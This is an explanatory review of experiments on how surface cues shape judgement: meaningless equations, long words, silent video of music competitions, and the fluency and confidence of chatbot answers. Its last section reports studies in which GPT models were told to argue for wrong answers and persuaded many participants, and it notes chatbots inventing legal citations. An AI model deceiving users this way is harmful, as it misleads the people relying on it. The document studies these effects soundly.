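In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested a similar idea on 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing in a foraging community and one about how a criminal record affects job prospects, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. At the end of one abstract, chosen at random, Eriksson had added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and the equation had nothing to do with the abstract.

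On average, the equation raised an abstract's rating by 4.7 points, but the effect depended on the reader's field.

| Field of degree | Readers | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

Only the last two increases are too large to attribute to chance. There were too few medical graduates to tell whether the equation impressed them.

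The equation raised ratings at least as much among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so some of the readers with degrees in the humanities or social science probably knew more about the subjects than those with degrees in mathematics or science. But they may have been less able to see that the equation was meaningless. Eriksson did not test this directly, and acknowledges that graduates in mathematics and science may differ from the others in some other way. The finding also rests on a single experiment.

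### Long words

If difficult material always impressed people who couldn't assess it, long words should work as well as equations. Many students seem to think so. Of 110 Stanford undergraduates whom Oppenheimer (2006) surveyed for *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, 86% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. (The paper's subtitle puts the same title in plainer words: "Problems with Using Long Words Needlessly".)

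The students' belief has some basis. People with large vocabularies tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and Oppenheimer cites a study in which students who used more long words in their assignments got better exam grades. Long words can therefore indicate ability when writers choose them naturally.

In Oppenheimer's first experiment, 71 students each read an extract from an application to study English literature at graduate level and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some extracts were unchanged, while in others Oppenheimer had replaced either a third or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus, if it had longer ones. The students' decisions were scored from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance). The average was 0.67 for the originals, −0.17 for the moderately complex versions and −2.1 for the most complex.

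Replacing words this way can produce clumsy sentences, so readers may have been reacting to bad writing. Oppenheimer's next experiment compared two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Thirty-nine students rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

| | Simpler translation | More complex translation |
|---|---|---|
| Students knew the author was Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Students did not know the author | 4.7 | 4.0 |

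Descartes's name raised the ratings about twice as much as the simpler translation did, but it did not remove the disadvantage of complex writing.

One translator may still have written better than the other, so for the third experiment Oppenheimer took an unusually wordy sociology abstract and used a thesaurus to replace its long words with shorter ones. The 85 students rated the author of the simplified version as more intelligent, at 4.80 compared with 4.26 for the original (d = 0.44). If mechanical replacement simply spoiled a text, the simplified version should have been rated lower.

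The evidence from each of these experiments is borderline. Oppenheimer reports all three differences as statistically significant, but the published test results correspond to p-values of about 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05, and psychologists usually require a value below 0.05. The results are more convincing together because the differences are all in the same direction, but they come from one paper and from students at one university.

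Oppenheimer attributes the lower ratings to the effort of reading. In the fourth experiment, readers also judged authors to be less intelligent when the same text was in a font that was hard to read. In the fifth, an obvious flaw unrelated to the author made the text hard to read, and readers overcorrected by judging the author more favourably. Listeners seem to find it harder to correct for poor sound. In *Dialing in to Digital Disruption*, Brown, McLennan and colleagues told participants in a simulated court about the source of the sound quality or about variations in it. Poor sound still counted against speakers when these instructions came before the recordings.

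### Why equations can help when long words hurt

Ease of reading and technical appearance are separate cues, and a change to a text can increase one while reducing the other. Oppenheimer replaced words with their longest synonyms, which made almost every sentence harder to read, but using a long synonym for a common word is weak evidence of specialist knowledge. Eriksson added only one sentence, containing an equation, and readers could skip it without losing the argument. The equation made the researchers appear to have mastered a technique that many readers had not.

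In an invented example, a reader's opinion of an author rises by 0.4 for each unit of ease and by 0.3 for each unit of technical appearance. Long words throughout a text lower its ease by 1 unit and raise its technical appearance by 0.5. A single equation lowers ease by only 0.25 and raises technical appearance by 1. The reader's opinion then changes by

long words: 0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.25

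equation: 0.4 × (−0.25) + 0.3 × 1 = +0.20.

To a mathematician who sees that the equation is meaningless, it doesn't make the explanation look more technical. It only makes the explanation harder to follow, so the change is −0.10.

Readers also have to decide whether a passage is hard because of the author or the subject. They generally expect writers to put things as simply as they can, so a hard passage may suggest that the ideas themselves are hard. This helps the author only if readers can't see a simpler way to say the same thing. Anyone who knows the word "use" can tell that "utilize" is unnecessary, but a reader who can't follow an equation can't tell whether the argument needs it.

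Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue that ease improves an evaluation if it helps someone reach a belief they prefer, and worsens it if it leads towards an unwelcome one. This is consistent with Scurich and Shniderman's experiments, in which readers' opinion of the same neuroscience depended on its conclusion.

The distinction between ease and technical appearance explains the pattern of results, but these experiments did not vary the two independently within the same text. Their readers and questions also differed. Oppenheimer mostly asked students how intelligent an author was, while Eriksson asked graduates about the quality of research. A reader could think an equation makes the research better without thinking more highly of its author.

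## Can observers pick the winner of a music competition from silent video?

The experiments on microphones and long words measured people's opinions of a speaker or author but did not test whether those opinions were right. Music competitions seem to allow such a test because each has an official winner. Researchers can play people a few seconds of each finalist's performance and count how often they pick the jury's winner. In several such experiments, people picked the winner more often from silent video than from sound alone. Psychologists call this the *sight-over-sound effect*.

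### Tsay's experiments

Chia-Jung Tsay, who first reported the effect, is a psychologist and a trained pianist. WGBH's *How to win that music competition* (2013) reports that she had noticed she seemed to do better in auditions when the judges could see her. She began by testing people with videos of her own performances in youth competitions, according to the Harvard Gazette (2013). The main experiments in *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013) used six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten international classical competitions, mostly for piano. Random guessing would have picked the winner 33.3% of the time.

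Most participants in the opening experiment expected sound to help them more than video. Participants chose which recordings they wanted, knowing that correct guesses would earn a bonus and that choosing both sound and video would reduce it. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) reports that 58.5% chose sound alone and 27.4% chose both, which leaves about 14% for silent video.

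The next four experiments tested how well people did with each kind of recording. The table shows how often they picked the winner.

| Participants | Silent video | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 novices | 52.5% | 25.5% | Not tested |
| 185 novices | 46.4% | 28.8% | 35.4% |
| 35 professional musicians | 46.6% | 20.5% | Not tested |
| 103 professional musicians | 47.0% | 25.7% | 29.5% |

People picked the winner more often than chance from silent video, but not from video with sound. With sound alone, they did worse than chance in all four experiments, by more than luck would explain, so they must have tended to prefer players whom the juries had placed second or third.

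The professionals did no better than the novices. Medical Xpress' *Appearance means more than sound when judging music, research finds* (2013) reports that Tsay recruited the professionals from conservatories, symphony orchestras and professional music organisations. Many of them were therefore probably judging an instrument other than their own.

To find out what the viewers were responding to, Tsay then reduced the videos to moving outlines, which removed most details of the players' faces and clothes. The 89 people who watched these still picked the winner 48.8% of the time, so movement alone seems to have been enough.

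In the last experiment, 262 people chose the player in each set who seemed the most confident, creative, involved, motivated, passionate or unique, instead of trying to pick the winner. The player who looked most passionate in silent video was the winner 59.6% of the time, but the one who looked most confident was the winner only 37.4% of the time. Choices from sound matched the winner between 26.1% (for creativity) and 39.5% (for confidence) of the time. Video was significantly better than sound for every trait except confidence. Winners stood out more for looking passionate than for looking confident, so the confidence heuristic doesn't explain the effect very well.

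### The same clips and new ones

All of these experiments used the same ten competitions. Testing more people on the same clips gives a better estimate of how people judge those clips, but it can't show whether other clips would give the same result. Mehr, Scannell and Winner therefore ran one experiment with Tsay's clips and two with new ones (*Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, 2018).

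| Players in each set | Chance level | Silent video | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three finalists, Tsay's clips | 33.3% | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% |
| Winner and runner-up, new clips | 50% | 51.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| Winner and a player eliminated earlier, new clips | 50% | 45.2% | 68.4% | 63.6% |

Mehr and colleagues repeated one of Tsay's experiments with 375 participants and nine of the ten original sets, and found a smaller effect. Viewers scored about 5 percentage points above chance, compared with 13 in Tsay's experiment. Participants also took a test of whether they could tell if two short melodies or rhythms were the same. Their scores on this test were unrelated to how often they picked the winner, with or without sound.

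For the experiment with runners-up, Mehr and colleagues took different six-second clips from comparable performances, often by the same musicians or from the same competitions. They used the same passage of music when both players had performed it, and otherwise tried to match the clips for style, difficulty and camera angle. The 300 participants saw or heard each pair twice, and this time viewers did no better than chance.

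Mehr and colleagues changed both the clips and the number of players, so they cannot say which change mattered. They point out that people can do well at choosing among three players without being able to recognise a winner. If one finalist always looks worst, a viewer who rules that player out and guesses between the other two will be right 50% of the time, about as often as Tsay's viewers were. The same viewer would do no better than chance if shown only the winner and the runner-up.

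Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality*, disagree that this experiment failed to replicate the effect. Mehr and colleagues had compared each score with chance, but Tsay claimed that people do better with video than with sound. When Chiba and colleagues compared the two groups directly, viewers did better than listeners (d = 0.42, p = 0.003).

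Both conclusions are correct because they answer different questions. Viewers did better than listeners, but only because the listeners did worse than chance. Viewers of the silent clips did no better at picking the winner than they would have by guessing at random.

The experiment with eliminated players reversed Tsay's result. Of its 150 participants, the 100 who could hear the music picked the winner over the weaker competitor about two thirds of the time, and the 50 who only watched did no better than chance.

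### When the players are closely matched

Chiba and colleagues suspected that the size of the gap in quality between players explained these conflicting results. They tested this in a registered report, a study whose plan reviewers accept before data collection. They used piano competitions and competitions for the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese folk lute. For each instrument, five pairs of clips compared a winner with the runner-up, and another five compared a winner with a lower-ranked player. All 155 Japanese participants judged every pair from six-second sound clips and from silent video.

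| Prediction | Piano | Shamisen |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the gap changes the balance between sight and sound | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Small gap: people do better with video | Confirmed (d = 0.71) | No meaningful difference (d = 0.02) |
| Large gap: people do better with sound | No meaningful difference (d = 0.09) | Confirmed (d = 0.37) |

The main prediction, that sound would become more useful relative to video as the gap grew, held for both instruments. But one of the other two predictions failed for each instrument, so the point at which sound becomes more useful than video evidently depends on more than the players' ranks.

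Chiba and colleagues suggest that silent video of the shamisen players gave viewers little information for judging them. The players often wore casual clothes such as jeans, while the pianists mostly wore formal dress. The shamisen players also moved less, and a fixed camera filmed them, whereas the cameras filming the pianists panned and zoomed.

It is harder to explain why sound gave no advantage for pianists. Three of the five lower-ranked pianists had reached the semi-final or come third, so they may have sounded almost as good as the winners. But Mehr and colleagues' American participants had picked the winner from the same clips 68.4% of the time.

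The piano results also bear on the idea that viewers only rule out the worst of three finalists. In an unplanned analysis, Chiba and colleagues found that viewers picked the winner over the runner-up more often than chance, both with Tsay's clips and with some of the new clips that Mehr and colleagues had used. With only two players to compare, viewers had no third finalist to rule out first. Chiba and colleagues nevertheless describe their participants' judgments in general as only slightly better than chance.

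Finalists in a music competition are likely to be close in ability because, as The Creativity Post's *Does style trump substance* points out, the weaker players have already been eliminated. The finalists all play extremely well, but the earlier rounds may not have evened out how impressive they look.

Suppose that a jury scores each player by the formula

score = 0.8 × sound + 0.2 × appearance.

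Among all entrants, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 10 points for sound marks and 4 points for appearance marks. Among the finalists, it is only 1 point for sound but still 4 for appearance. If the marks are normally distributed and appearance is unrelated to sound, the jury's choices between two players will be as follows.

| | Two random entrants | Two finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in the score due to sound | 8 points | 0.8 points |
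| Spread in the score due to appearance | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| The player with the higher mark for sound wins | 97% | 75% |
| The player with the higher mark for appearance wins | 53% | 75% |

This jury gives sound four times as much weight as appearance throughout the competition. In the first round, appearance hardly affects who wins, but in the final it affects the result as much as sound does. Someone who watched only the finalists might wrongly conclude that the jury weighted the two equally.

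In this example, a perfect listener would predict the final as well as a perfect viewer. Real listeners have a harder task because they must hear a difference of about one point in six seconds of music, while viewers must see a difference of about four points. That would explain why people do better with silent video when the players are closely matched, even if juries care mostly about sound.

Only some of Tsay's own results fit this explanation. According to Chiba and colleagues, in two of her additional experiments with youth competitions, where players differ more in quality, people did about equally well with video and with sound (70% and 69% in one experiment, 56% and 53% in the other). But in Tsay's 2014 study of ensembles, participants tried to tell clips of the world's ten top-ranked orchestras from clips of regional or university orchestras. They were right 64.3% of the time with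 silent video and 53.0% with sound, where chance was 50%. Listeners couldn't hear the difference in six seconds, even though the gap in quality should have been large.

### Ensembles, brass bands and violinists

Most of Tsay's 2014 experiments used the finals of eight ensemble competitions, with three groups in each. In one experiment, novices who watched silent video picked the winning group 46.4% of the time. They also did better than chance when they saw only the group's leader, such as the first violinist of a string quartet, but not when they saw only another member.

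In *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, Wilbiks and Yi (2022) showed the same silent clips of ensembles to 96 other novices, who picked the winner 35.0% of the time. The margin of error runs from about 32% to 38%, which includes chance but not Tsay's 46.4%. Wilbiks and Yi calculated that their data are 4.7 times as likely if people have no ability to pick the winner as if they have some.

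This is strong evidence against Tsay's result for ensembles, because the clips were the same, but weaker evidence about sight and sound in general. Wilbiks and Yi's abstract also mentions sound, but they tested only silent video, so their experiment can't show whether people would have done even worse by listening.

Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025) used new clips of Japanese high-school brass bands. Each of their ten sets contained three bands playing the same passage of the same piece, filmed from similar angles. All the bands had won gold awards in regional competitions, but only one in each set had gone on to the national competition. The 301 participants tried to pick that band after seeing the clips, hearing them or both.

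| Participants | Silent video | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 people with brass band experience | 37.1% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| 78 other musicians | 49.5% | 29.4% | 31.6% |
| 52 non-musicians | 43.2% | 35.7% | 37.9% |
| Everyone | 40.9% | 35.6% | 35.5% |

Participants overall did better than chance, but the differences between the three kinds of recording were small enough to be due to luck. The sight-over-sound effect was clear only among musicians who had never played in a brass band. Those who had played in one did better than chance with sound alone, so relevant experience may help people hear differences that others miss.

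Samma and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on musical experience, but the evidence that non-musicians are immune is weak. Only 18 non-musicians watched the silent clips, and they still did better on average than those who could hear the music. A larger group might well have shown the effect.

Vogt and colleagues also used closely matched clips, this time of violinists in the semi-finals of four international competitions. The three players in each set performed the same passage, filmed with similar camera positions and movements. The clips lasted 16 to 25 seconds, long enough for a complete musical phrase. Each of the 104 participants judged two competitions from video with sound, and the other two from sound alone and from silent video separately.

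Observers picked the eventual winner 50.5% of the time from silent video, 35.1% from sound alone and 38.0% from video with sound. Only the score for silent video was clearly above chance, and it was significantly higher than the other two. Professional violinists and violists did better than other participants when they could only listen, which fits the results for brass bands, but there were only six of these professionals.

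Vogt and colleagues also had participants rate each performance on qualities such as authenticity. In at least 93% of cases, the player a participant picked as the winner had also received that participant's highest rating, sometimes tied with another player. Participants were therefore probably choosing the performances they thought were best, rather than guessing what a jury would like.

### Clip choice, length and camera work

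Mehr and colleagues worried that Tsay's clips might favour the winners. They reviewed the videos and found differences in how clearly the player's hands were shown, how revealing the player's clothes were, and whether the camera moved. Whoever selected six seconds from a long performance could also have unintentionally favoured a visually striking moment. Showing only an outline of the moving player doesn't rule out bias, since the outline could still reflect the choice of moment and the movement of the camera.

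They predicted that the effect would disappear with matched clips. The violin study is the best evidence against this prediction, because viewers still did well when the music and camera work were nearly the same. The brass band study partly supports the prediction, since the overall effect was too small to be certain.

The number of competitions matters as well as how closely the clips match. Suppose that everyone recognises the winner of one of the four violin competitions, perhaps because she moves with unusual energy, and guesses in the other three. The average score would then be

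(1 + 3 × 1/3) / 4 = 50%,

almost exactly what Vogt and colleagues found. A single striking player could therefore produce the whole result, however many people took part. This is less likely for Tsay's clips, because Mehr and colleagues found that the pattern was consistent across the nine sets they used.

Chiba and colleagues give examples of how much the results can depend on individual players. In one piano pair, viewers picked the wrong player more often than not, possibly because the winner made unusual facial expressions while the runner-up looked calm. In one shamisen pair, listeners did worse than viewers, possibly because the low-ranked player's instrument had a striking sound that novices mistook for better playing.

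Six seconds may also give a fairer sample of how someone looks than of how well they play. A pianist's way of moving may change little during a performance, while the control of a long phrase or the build-up to a climax can take minutes to hear. The juries heard whole performances, so they could have chosen the winner for musical reasons that the participants had no chance to notice.

Minute-long clips do not seem to solve this problem. *Sound Judgment* (Scannell, 2014), the undergraduate thesis that preceded the study by Mehr and colleagues, quotes Tsay as saying that people given sound, or sound and video, still performed at chance with clips of up to 60 seconds. Tsay also reported that her findings held with clips of one and three seconds. She did not say how people did with a minute of silent video, and Scannell could not obtain the data.

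Scannell had 112 students judge 60-second clips of pairs of pianists, in which one had won and the other had not reached the final. The students did no better than chance with sound, silent video or both. When another 69 students judged six-second clips, they did better than chance only with sound. Scannell suggests that students who had a minute to think may have second-guessed a good first impression. Each group in the 60-second experiment had fewer than 50 students, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to pick the winner.

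### Juries who could see the players

In all these experiments, the correct answer is the player the jury chose, and the juries watched the players as well as listening to them. The experiments therefore measure how well appearance predicts a jury's verdict, not how well it predicts musical skill.

The same problem would arise if researchers tested whether a confident tone indicates a good surgeon by comparing observers' choices with patients' choices. If the patients had met the surgeons and been impressed by those who sounded confident, observers who heard a few seconds of each surgeon's voice would often pick the surgeon most patients had chosen. This would show that observers and patients respond to the same tone, but not how well the surgeons operate.

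Tom Stafford made this objection in The Conversation soon after Tsay's study appeared. In his view, silent video gives viewers the same biases as the jury and doesn't help them recognise better playing. He adds that jurors often disagree about who should win. If the finalists are almost equally good, even an ideal listener might often disagree with the official result.

Tsay drew a different conclusion about the juries. In an interview with the American radio network NPR, which WGBH carried on its website, she said that the jurors had "heavily overweighted visual information at the expense of sound". If juries ignored appearance, and appearance had no connection with how well people play, silent video could not predict their verdicts. But the prediction would succeed if either of these conditions failed:

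- the players who look best also play best, and the jury rewards their playing
- the jury rewards players for how they look, whether or not they play better.

The results don't show how much each of these contributes. Tsay thinks video conveys passion, involvement and creativity better than sound does, and that these qualities are part of a good performance, so she does not regard the viewers' judgments as superficial. On this view, a jury that responds to a player's movements is judging properly, as long as the competition is meant to reward more than the sound.

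Movement could also be a sign of technical skill. A violinist who has mastered a difficult passage may be free to move with the music, while one who is struggling may stiffen. But Mehr and colleagues' experiment with eliminated players counts against this explanation. If movement reveals skill, it should be most useful when the players differ most in skill, yet viewers did no better than chance in that experiment, where the differences were largest.

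Other features of a player's appearance, such as sex, have no plausible connection with skill. In Chiba and colleagues' study, 13 of the pairs consisted of a man and a woman. Viewers picked the winner 64% of the time on average when the man had won and 56% when the woman had. This could reflect a weak tendency to choose men, but the woman had won in only four pairs, and the study was not designed to test for such a bias.

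Tsay concluded more broadly that "people actually depend primarily on visual information" when they judge music. The scores of participants who received both sound and video give reason to doubt this. If they had relied mainly on what they saw, they should have scored about as well as those who watched without sound. In Tsay's experiment with 103 professionals, they scored 29.5%, much closer to the 25.7% of those who only listened than to the 47.0% of those who only watched. The violin study showed the same pattern, but when Mehr and colleagues repeated Tsay's experiment, participants with both sound and video scored closer to those who only watched.

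Similar scores do not prove that two groups chose the same players, but the simplest reading is that people use the music when they can hear it. Tsay argues that the sound distracted them from more useful visual information. That is true if the aim is to predict the jury's choice, but they may have been right to listen if the aim is to find the best player, even though listening made them disagree with the official result.

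A better way to test whether appearance sways people is to change the video and keep the music the same, which doesn't require a jury's verdict. Samma and colleagues cite an experiment by Behne and Wöllner in which people evaluated a performance differently when the video changed, although the sound was identical. Wilbiks and Yi describe a study in which Griffiths and Reay combined sound and video from a good and a poor performance. People rated poor sound with good video above good sound with poor video. That study used only four clips, but it shows that appearance can sometimes outweigh a difference in the quality of the sound.

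Vogt and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 1,298 participants, which found that people rated performances more highly when they could see as well as hear them (d = 0.51). These results are stronger evidence than the competition experiments that appearance affects judgments of music. They do not show that appearance decides competitions, because the participants were not jurors choosing between finalists.

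Researchers would need a verdict from experts who had heard the full performances without seeing the players, as in some orchestras' screened auditions, to test whether silent video reveals who plays best. If viewers of the silent video could predict that verdict, movement would be a valid cue to musical skill. If they could predict only the verdicts of juries who had also seen the players, the viewers and juries would probably share a bias.

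## Do people take an AI system's fluent, confident answers as a sign that it is right?

Chatbot users see only the text of an answer, with no face or posture to judge. The text is usually well written, sounds sure and arrives quickly. Users who can't check the substance have to rely on these features and on what they already believe about AI. In experiments, people overestimate how often such answers are right and often follow them when they are wrong. It is less clear how much the style contributes, because few studies have changed an answer's style while keeping its content the same.

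### Why smooth prose reveals little about an AI answer

People who don't know the answer to a question usually hesitate, stay vague or get details wrong when they try to explain it, so a smooth explanation is some evidence of knowledge. Chatbots run on large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, and a model can do this equally well for a right answer and a wrong one. When it does, smooth prose doesn't help readers judge whether the answer is right, just as a confident tone doesn't help people judge advisers once the incompetent ones have taken lessons in public speaking.

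In *Why we believe chatbots*, Jaidka and Cai (2026) review research on trust in chatbots and conclude that fluency is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. Chatbots have invented convincingly formatted medical references and legal citations, and some of the legal citations ended up in court filings. Jaidka and Cai partly attribute this to the standard tests of language models, which reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. A wrong answer may therefore sound as confident as a right one.

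If a chatbot is right 95% of the time on some kind of question, it is reasonable to trust its answers to such questions, however they are worded. But users can't tell from the wording which 5% of the answers are wrong.

### Users' confidence and the model's own

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and these probabilities match its accuracy reasonably well. An answer with a probability of 0.46 is much more likely to be wrong than one with a probability of 0.95. Users don't normally see these numbers, so they have to guess from the prose how reliable an answer is.

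In the first experiment of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models got between 50% and 63% of the questions right. Participants overestimated this accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did.

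The choice of questions probably added to the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, so the set contained unusually many doubtful answers. Someone who went by a model's usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones within the set.

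In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers changed the explanations so that each opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence and had one of three lengths. Participants' confidence varied with the wording. It also rose with length, even though the model had chosen its answer before writing the explanation, so a longer explanation could not improve the answer.

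Because the answers stayed the same, this is direct evidence that how an AI system presents an answer affects whether people believe it. However, a longer explanation may also give more reasons, so length isn't purely a matter of style.

When the wording matched the model's own confidence, participants' estimates came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To see why matching helps, suppose a model is 90% confident of 50 answers and 40% confident of another 50, and both figures are accurate, so 65 of the 100 answers are right. The table gives the Brier score (lower is better) for three hypothetical users who take the wording at face value.

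| How the answers sound | What the user believes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All very sure | Each is 85% likely to be right | 0.268 |
| All equally cautious | Each is 65% likely to be right | 0.228 |
| Sure or unsure, matching the model's confidence | Half are 90% likely, half 40% | 0.165 |

Hedging every answer corrects the user's overconfidence but doesn't help them decide which answers to accept. More than half of the improvement comes from hedging only the doubtful answers.

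Simple language may also make AI text more persuasive. Jaidka and Cai describe a study in which readers found scientists more credible when GPT, rather than a person, had summarised their papers, largely because GPT used simpler language. Students in Oppenheimer's study likewise thought better of authors who used shorter words. But the GPT and human summaries may have differed in other ways too, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about style than an experiment that changes only the wording.

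### Does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

Users can also ask a chatbot how sure it is. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared how confident chatbots and people said they were on five kinds of task. In the first study, ChatGPT-3.5, Google's Bard and 502 Americans predicted the results of American football games during the 2023–24 season. After predicting a week's games, they estimated how many of their predictions would be right.

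| Forecaster | Predictions that were right | Predictions expected to be right | Average gap in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

The last column counts errors in both directions, so overconfident and underconfident people don't cancel each other out. By this measure, ChatGPT was significantly better calibrated than people. With about 14 games a week, luck alone would give even a perfectly calibrated forecaster an average gap of about 10 points, so ChatGPT could hardly have done better. Bard's estimates were 9 points too high on average, which was borderline statistically significant.

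These results come from nine weeks of predictions from ChatGPT and ten from Bard. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both 2023 models, so the figures are a poor guide to the chatbots people use in late 2026. Some earlier studies that Cash and colleagues cite found that language models can state well-calibrated confidence, but others found that they tend to be overconfident, as people do, especially on tasks that require expertise.

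### People attribute more confidence to machines

AI systems rarely volunteer how confident they are, which leaves people to infer it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on these inferences, with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, participants watched a person and a robot decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. The same rules generated both agents' choices and response times. The table shows the average ratings in this experiment and in four others that compared AI with a person.

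| What participants watched | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Robot or person finding the pattern | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| The same, with faster and more regular responses | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| "Computer algorithm" or person finding the pattern | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Algorithm or person comparing countries' populations | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Algorithm or person naming the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. In the third experiment, the algorithm and the person differed only in how they were labeled.

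Participants also treated speed as a sign of confidence, and the effect was about a quarter stronger for the robot than for the person. Speed can be a valid cue between people. In Pulford and colleagues' pairs, the students who suggested an answer first tended to have the better evidence. But a chatbot's speed probably depends much more on its computers and the length of its reply than on whether the answer is right.

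Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute more confidence to machines than to humans because they expect machines to be more accurate, at least on tasks that seem to suit machines. Two results from the first experiment fit this explanation. The difference in confidence attributed to the robot and the person was largest when participants began watching the robot, and especially large if they had just watched the person.

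The final experiment tested the explanation directly. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The algorithms then performed equally well, but participants still rated the one with the better record as more confident (58.9 compared with 55.1). Believing that an algorithm is more accurate can therefore make the same behaviour look more confident.

None of these agents wrote or said anything, so fluent language cannot explain the results. Users may assume a chatbot is confident before reading its answer. This complicates studies of real chatbots, because users who accept an answer may be responding to the prose, their opinion of AI, or both.

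### Assistants that are always right or always wrong

People might correct a mistaken first impression as they get to know an assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

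In the first three experiments, the assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always for the wrong answer. A mixed assistant, used in only some experiments, was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often it persuaded them. Participants who received feedback learned the right answer after every conversation.

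| Participants' first answer to the final question | Feedback? | Helpful assistant | Mixed assistant | Unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Sure, and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, who discussed a final question they had been unsure about. The last two rows come from the third experiment, with 420 students. In that experiment, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to a final question that students had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average.

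Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong all four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right all four times (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). With feedback, people relied less on the unhelpful assistant, as they do with human advisers who keep making mistakes. But unsure participants still accepted its answer 61% of the time, compared with the roughly 40% that their own doubts would explain. On a question with two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the listener can choose the other answer.

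Feedback also made a helpful assistant's later mistake more convincing. In the third experiment, the helpful assistant persuaded 67% of participants to give up a right answer when feedback had confirmed its good record, but only 38% when it had not. The 67% had reason to switch, because they had just learned that the assistant had been right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

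Participants sometimes recognised that an assistant was unreliable but followed its advice anyway. In the first experiment, they rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still let it change most of their final answers. In the second, without feedback, they noticed that the unhelpful assistant made more errors than the helpful one but followed both equally.

### What conversation adds

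Jones and colleagues tested whether conversation mattered by giving some participants in the third experiment a single line that named an answer without reasons. These hints changed 17% of final answers, while conversations changed 42%. Knowing what an AI system recommends therefore accounts for only part of its influence.

Hints also had more influence when the assistant had a good record. Among participants who received feedback, hints from the helpful assistant changed 25% of final answers, compared with 6% for hints from the unhelpful one. People can evidently learn how far to trust a source from its answers alone, without conversation. On the main measure, a good record did not add significantly more influence in conversation than it did with hints. Changes in participants' confidence suggested a larger benefit in conversation, but this result only just reached statistical significance.

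Conversation sometimes helped people recognise the truth. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, participants without feedback who disagreed with the assistant switched to 81% of the right answers it argued for and 48% of the wrong ones. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. So participants found the arguments for wrong answers less convincing, but this did not make them warier of the assistant in the final round.

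This advantage for the truth depended on how sure people were of their own answer. According to a model of all four experiments, when participants had been 90% sure, an assistant arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood. When they had been 50% sure, the advantage was about 1 point. Users probably ask chatbots mostly about things they are unsure of, where the quality of the argument protects them least.

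In the fourth experiment, which involved 386 people recruited online, some received advice from OpenAI's GPT-5 and others from a fellow participant. Both kinds of adviser had been told which answer to defend, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65%. Some had agreed from the start, but the gap was larger in first conversations that began with a disagreement, where people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 50%.

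| Share won over in the final conversation | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Human adviser | 51% | 45% |

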